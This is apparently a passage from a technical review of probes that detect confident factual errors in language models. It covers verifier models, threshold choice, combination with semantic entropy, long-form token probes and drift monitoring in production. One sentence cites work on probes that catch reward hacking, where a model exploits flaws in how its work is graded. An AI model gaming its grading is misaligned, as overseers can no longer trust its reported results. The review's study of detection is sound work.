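With a large verifier, the original model's hidden states barely improve the score. The probe on Llama-3.1-70B scores 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the probe on the original model. For Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination gives the original model's probe zero weight. About nine tenths of the improvement from 0.825 to 0.879 is therefore possible without using the hidden states of the model that made the error.

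A large verifier should also beat the simpler method of having the same model answer the question. Suppose Llama-3.1-70B's answers match one in ten of the smaller model's self-consistent errors and nine in ten of its correct answers. Flagging every disagreement would then give an AUROC of (0.9 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.90, slightly better than the trained probes. Reading an answer takes less compute than generating one, but the difference is small for answers of a few tokens. Anyone with enough compute to run the larger model on every question could also use its answers instead of the smaller model's.

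Another reason for caution about Llama-3.1-70B is that it also graded the answers. If it misgraded an answer, a probe on its hidden states might reproduce the mistake and be scored as correct. This affects the highest score in the first table, the 0.93 for Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA. The effect is probably small, since Qwen2.5-72B, which did no grading, performs almost as well in the second table.

The small verifiers are more informative about what probes detect. A model with 3 billion parameters presumably knows less than one with 7 billion, and it did not produce the answer. Yet a probe on its hidden states scores 0.813, only 0.012 below the probe on the model that made the errors. Much of what the original probe uses must therefore be available to any model that reads the question and answer, such as the question's difficulty, the answer's wording or widely known facts. This weakens the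 case that probes on self-consistent errors mainly detect knowledge that only the original model has and that it failed to use.

Adding a small verifier still raises the AUROC by 0.01 for the Qwen model and 0.02 for the Llama model. Tan and colleagues suggest choosing a verifier from a different model family, which fits the low overlap between models' errors. But averaging two imperfect detectors often helps even when neither has new information. Combining two probes on different layers of the original model would show how much of the gain comes from averaging.

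### Checking answers against a passage

A model reading an answer does not need to know the facts if it has a text to check the answer against. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) studies systems that retrieve passages and write an answer from them. A separate observer model reads the passages, the question and the finished response. The probe, a logistic regression on the observer's hidden states, then predicts whether the response contains anything that the passages do not support. Because the responses are long, the probe uses the average of the hidden states over all the response's tokens.

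Rathmayr and colleagues trained their probes on 15,090 labelled responses from RAGTruth, a benchmark with answers from six models, including GPT-4. On 2,700 test responses, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 with four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. When asked directly whether the response was supported, the same observers reached only 0.42 to 0.73, though Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt. Increasing the observer's size from 3 to 14 billion parameters raised the probe's AUROC by only 0.015. In the test by Tan and colleagues, where the verifier had to rely on its own knowledge, an increase from 3 to 70 billion raised AUROC by 0.06. The comparison is rough, but it supports the view that large verifiers help mostly because they store more knowledge.

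The probe also works on models whose answers were not in its training data. When Rathmayr and colleagues removed one of the six models' responses from the training data, the AUROC on that model's responses fell by at most about 0.02. Reusing labelled answers is thus much safer when the observer's input includes the evidence. The same method can check closed models, whose hidden states are not available.

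The type of training data still matters. Probes trained on 100,000 or more question-answering examples without passages scored 0.16 to 0.24 lower on RAGTruth than probes trained on 15,090 RAGTruth responses, although the two groups also differed in a few technical details. On HaluEval, a second benchmark, the RAGTruth probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries.

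Rathmayr and colleagues did not select for errors made with high certainty, but certainty should matter less when the probe checks an answer against a passage. If the passage names Canberra as Australia's capital, "Sydney" is unsupported regardless of the model's certainty. If the passage itself is wrong, the probe will classify a false answer that matches it as supported.

Their probe is trained on the hidden states of one particular observer, just as an ordinary probe is trained on those of the model that gives the answers. They expect it to fail on any other observer's hidden states, but did not test this. They once accidentally loaded the same observer at a different numerical precision, and even that lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16.

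## Setting a threshold and using the probe with a sampling score

To use a probe, someone has to choose the score above which an answer is withheld or checked. AUROC is not enough to choose this threshold, because it does not depend on how rare errors are. Among the answers a model gives with high certainty, errors can be so rare that even a good probe flags mostly correct answers.

### Rare errors and false alarms

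The made-up model from the discussion of grading mistakes answers 10,000 questions, this time with perfect labels. Its samples all agree on 6,700 of them, and these unanimous answers include 6,500 correct and 200 wrong. The other 3,300 answers are scattered, with 1,500 correct and 1,800 wrong. The probe is meant to find the 200 unanimous errors.

Suppose again that the scores of errors and correct answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the threshold flags a share f of the correct answers, then

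share of errors caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − Φ⁻¹(1 − f))

For an AUROC of 0.80 and f = 0.05, this is Φ(1.19 − 1.645), or about 0.32. The probe catches 65 of the 200 errors and raises 325 false alarms, so its precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) is 65 / 390, or 17 percent. With an AUROC of 0.87, it catches 96 errors and its precision is 23 percent. These AUROCs are close to the averages Tan and colleagues found on self-consistent errors, the lower one without a verifier model and the higher one with it.

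| False alarm rate | False alarms | Errors caught, AUROC 0.80 | False alarms per error caught | Errors caught, AUROC 0.87 | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 130 | 39 | 3.3 | 64 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 325 | 65 | 5.0 | 96 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 650 | 93 | 7.0 | 124 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 1,300 | 127 | 10.2 | 155 | 8.4 |

The precision is low mostly because the errors are rare. On a balanced test set of 200 errors and 200 correct answers, the weaker probe would catch the same 65 errors with 10 false alarms, a precision of 87 percent. In use, there are 32.5 correct answers for every error, so even a probe that caught all 200 errors would have a precision of only 38 percent if it flagged 5 percent of the correct answers.

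*HalluPeer* (2026) gives a real example, using detectors that read text instead of hidden states. Of 1,161 peer reviews of scientific papers, 20 contained hallucinations. A fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model caught all 20, but it flagged 272 reviews, so its precision was 7 percent. Claude Opus 4.7, prompted but not fine-tuned, caught 17 and flagged about three of the sound reviews (0.3 percent). When errors are this rare, reducing false alarms usually improves precision more than catching the last few errors.

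### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example with an AUROC of 0.80, an answer that scores exactly at the 5 percent threshold has about a 10 percent chance of being wrong. Flagging it makes sense only if letting an error through is at least nine times as bad as flagging a correct answer. That may be true of medical advice, but probably not of a trivia game. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tests a detector that may flag up to 30 percent of correct answers, and warns that users need to check whether such a limit suits their needs. In the example, a 30 percent limit would allow up to 1,950 false alarms.

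One can also choose the threshold based on the error rate that users will accept. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* uses calibration questions to find the highest threshold that keeps the error rate among the answers the system still gives at or below a target. In the example, 3 percent of the unanimous answers are wrong before any filtering. A probe with an AUROC of 0.80, set to a 5 percent false alarm rate, lowers this to 2.1 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent would require withholding about a third of the correct answers.

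The probe's raw output is a poor guide to the threshold, because it depends on the proportions in the training set. A logistic regression's output can be read as a probability only if errors are as common in use as they were in training. Otherwise it needs a correction:

odds in use = odds from the probe × (errors per correct answer in use) / (errors per correct answer in training)

If half of the training answers were errors, a probe output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an answer is wrong. When the probe is used on 200 errors and 6,500 correct answers, the odds are 9 × 200 / 6,500 = 0.28, a probability of 22 percent. The usual cut-off of 0.5 would flag 28 percent of the correct answers, or about 1,800, and catch 145 of the 200 errors.

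The correction is exact only if the training errors resemble the errors in use, and oversampling changes the mix of training errors. Setting the threshold on new answers in their natural proportions is therefore safer. The builder can set the false alarm rate at 5 percent using only unanimous correct answers, which are plentiful. With 1,000 of these answers, the true rate will probably be between 3.6 and 6.4 percent, but with 100 it could be from about 1 to 9 percent.

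Precision is also fairly easy to measure, since a person can check 100 flagged answers. Measuring how many errors the probe misses is harder. In the example, 135 errors remain among 6,310 unflagged answers, so a person who checked 500 of those answers would find only about 11 errors.

### Dividing the work between two detectors

A sampling score cannot separate the 200 unanimous errors from the 6,500 unanimous correct answers, and a probe trained only on certain errors may do badly on scattered ones. The simplest combination gives each detector the answers it suits:

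1. Draw ten more answers to the question and group them by meaning.
2. If there is more than one group, flag the answer when its semantic entropy exceeds a threshold.
3. If all the answers have the same meaning, flag the answer when the probe's score exceeds a separate threshold.

The scattered answers about STARD10 would go to step 2, and ten answers of "Sydney" would go to step 3. This split also makes the probe easier to train. The probe scores only unanimous answers, so its training set doesn't need scattered ones, and there is no need to oversample or worry about a loss on scattered errors.

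In the example, flagging every scattered answer would catch 1,800 errors and raise 1,500 false alarms, less than one per error. The probe with an AUROC of 0.80 raises five false alarms for each error it catches. A builder who can tolerate that rate should therefore already be flagging nearly all the scattered answers. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) gives another reason to use the probe only on unanimous answers. On errors of all kinds, scores based on output confidence beat probes in every model it tested with more than 410 million parameters.

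The alternative is to blend the two scores into one, as *Entropy Alone* does with a logistic regression on semantic entropy and an ordinary probe's score. Many of Qwen3-4B's answers to TriviaQA questions had zero entropy, and the probe often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores than the correct ones. For Ministral-8B on BioASQ, blended scores could bring the error rate down to 15 percent without withholding nearly all answers, which no threshold on an entropy score could do.

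The paper's detailed results for blending are mixed, although it describes the improvement as consistent. The blend had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy alone in only 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its average was slightly lower (0.758 compared with 0.763). For Ministral-8B on medical questions, blending lowered the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.63. One likely reason is that the regression was fitted on the same 700 answers as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on answers it was trained on, so the regression probably gave the probe too much weight. Fitting the blend on held-out answers would avoid this. Handling unanimous answers separately limits the harm from a bad probe, because the probe then cannot override a useful entropy score.

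Both methods need ten extra answers per question, which removes the probe's main computational advantage. Li and colleagues found that gathering the evidence often accounts for most of a detector's computation. Replacing the samples with a semantic entropy probe requires less computation. In *Entropy Alone*, a blend of two probes had an average AUROC of 0.82 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was larger on BioASQ (0.73 compared with 0.76) and on the medical questions (0.66 compared with 0.70).

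### When to consult a second model

Xue and colleagues instead propose a two-stage scheme that accepts unanimous answers without consulting a second model. It measures the average distance in meaning between ten sampled answers, accepts the answer if the distance is below a lower threshold, and flags it if the distance is above an upper threshold. A second model answers the question ten times only if the distance falls between the thresholds, and the scheme then flags the answer if the two models disagree too much. This is meant to save computation, since consulting a 70-billion-parameter model about every answer from a 7-billion-parameter model adds about ten times the original computation.

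Ten answers of "Sydney" have a distance of about zero, so the scheme normally accepts them without asking the second model, which might have answered "Canberra". The lower threshold, which Xue and colleagues set using validation data, affects how many unanimous errors get through. To keep 95 percent of the improvement from a second model, Llama-3-70B had to answer 72 to 87 percent of the questions, depending on the dataset. In the made-up example, only 33 percent of answers are scattered, so sending 72 percent to a second model would mean sending more than half of the unanimous ones. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from highly consistent answers, which would go unchecked if the second model received fewer questions.

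For errors made with high certainty, it makes more sense to check the unanimous answers that the probe flags than to withhold them. Suppose a web search or a larger model recognises 90 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 2 percent of correct answers. Checking the 390 flagged answers would confirm about 59 errors and reject six or seven correct answers, so precision would rise from 17 to 90 percent. A random sample of 390 unanimous answers would include only about 12 errors, so the probe can be quite useful for choosing what to check despite its low precision.

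### Answers longer than a phrase

In everyday use, one answer often contains dozens of claims, some true and some false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. Claude 4 Sonnet first used web search to label the names, dates, citations and other specific details in long answers as supported or not. A linear probe on a layer near the end of the model estimates the probability that each token belongs to an unsupported detail, and each detail gets the highest score among its tokens.

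On long factual answers, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.85 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.72 and 0.71 for semantic entropy. Adding small trainable matrices to the model's layers, a technique called LoRA, raised the probe's AUROC to 0.89 and 0.90. At a 10 percent false alarm rate, the LoRA probes caught 68 and 72 percent of the unsupported details.

False alarms add up quickly in long answers. If an answer contains 30 correct details and the probe has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging each one, it will flag three on average. Only 4 percent of such answers would get through without a false alarm. To limit false alarms to 5 percent of these answers, the false alarm rate per detail would have to be below 0.2 percent. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which uses hallucination probes as a training signal, counts false alarms per answer, a measure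 closer to what a user would experience.

The probe may also learn from its labels to flag obscure facts. Obeso and colleagues labelled details as hallucinated when Claude could not verify them, so true but obscure facts could be labelled as errors. In a test on text with known errors, the labelling system wrongly marked 16 percent of the unaltered details as errors.

Obeso and colleagues do not report separate results for errors made with high certainty. Their TriviaQA test set contains only questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five or wrongly five times out of five, but the wrong answers may differ from each other. The semantic entropy scores limit how many errors could have been unanimous. Semantic entropy can have an AUROC of at most 0.5 on errors with zero entropy and at most 1 on the rest, so its overall AUROC of 0.81 for the 70B model means that at most 38 percent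 of that model's errors had zero entropy. If the share was that high, the linear probe's overall AUROC of 0.95 would imply at least 0.86 on those errors. A smaller share would lower that minimum, so this only hints that the probe works on them.

Probes trained on short answers transfer poorly to long ones. Their AUROC on long answers was about 0.10 lower than that of probes trained on long answers, and training on more short examples did not close the gap. The drop was less than 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were used on short ones. A specialised probe trained on trivia questions would probably need new training data before being used on long answers.

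LoRA probes worked on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models and had each model read the others' answers. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the model's own answers. Probes on larger models did better, and answers from smaller models were easier to judge. This fits the results with small verifier models.

Obeso and colleagues also stopped the model and made it decline to answer whenever a token's score exceeded 0.5. The table shows the effect on SimpleQA, in answers per 1,000 questions.

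| Model | Correct answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 |

The probes removed 80 to 87 percent of the wrong answers but also 46 to 71 percent of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production. Wrong answers far outnumber correct ones on SimpleQA, so the trade-off looks better there than it would on a dataset with a larger share of correct answers. If the 70B model's probe removed the same shares of correct and wrong answers from the 6,700 unanimous answers in the example, it would withhold about 3,600 correct answers to stop 165 errors.

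### Use in production and signs of failure

No one seems to have publicly reported production use of a probe trained on errors made with high certainty. The closest recent systems detect other problems. *Token-Level Truth*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, describes a production tool that flags claims unsupported by the data the model received. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that can detect reward hacking (a model exploiting flaws in how its work is graded) in real time and at scale.

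A builder who deploys such a probe should watch for a change in the number of alarms after a model update. The update may have moved the hidden states, or users may be asking different questions. Running a fixed set of old questions and answers through both versions of the model distinguishes the two explanations, because any change in the scores must then come from the model. A fall in alarms matters as much as a rise, since a probe that has stopped working may stop raising alarms.

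Small changes in the daily number of flagged answers are usually due to chance. In the example, the probe flags 5.8 percent of unanimous answers, so it should flag about 12 on a day with 200 of them, but anything from 5 to 18 would be normal. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that one common statistic for detecting changes in data raised a false alarm on nearly every one of 30 days when batches had fewer than 200 examples.

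Another warning sign is an alarm rate that varies by topic. More alarms on medical questions could mean that the model makes more medical errors, so the comparison should use only answers known to be correct. Suppose the probe flags 15 percent of correct medical answers and 3 percent of other correct answers. If a sixth of the correct answers are medical, the overall false alarm rate is 5 percent, which looks acceptable, but correct medical answers are flagged five times as often as the others. Separate thresholds for each topic would even out the false alarm rates, though the probe may still be detecting little more than the topic.

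Instructions that give the model a role can also distort the scores. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models labeled as true 41 to 89 percent of the falsehoods believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6 percent normally, and the readings of truth probes shifted in the same direction. If an error probe behaves similarly, a new system prompt could make the model less accurate while lowering the probe's scores.

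Wrongly withheld answers are the easiest failure to overlook, because users never learn that the answers were correct. The builder therefore has to store withheld answers and regularly check a random sample. In the example, about 17 of every 100 withheld answers should be real errors. If a sample of 100 contains only five, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the builder should stop withholding answers until a new threshold or a retrained probe does better.
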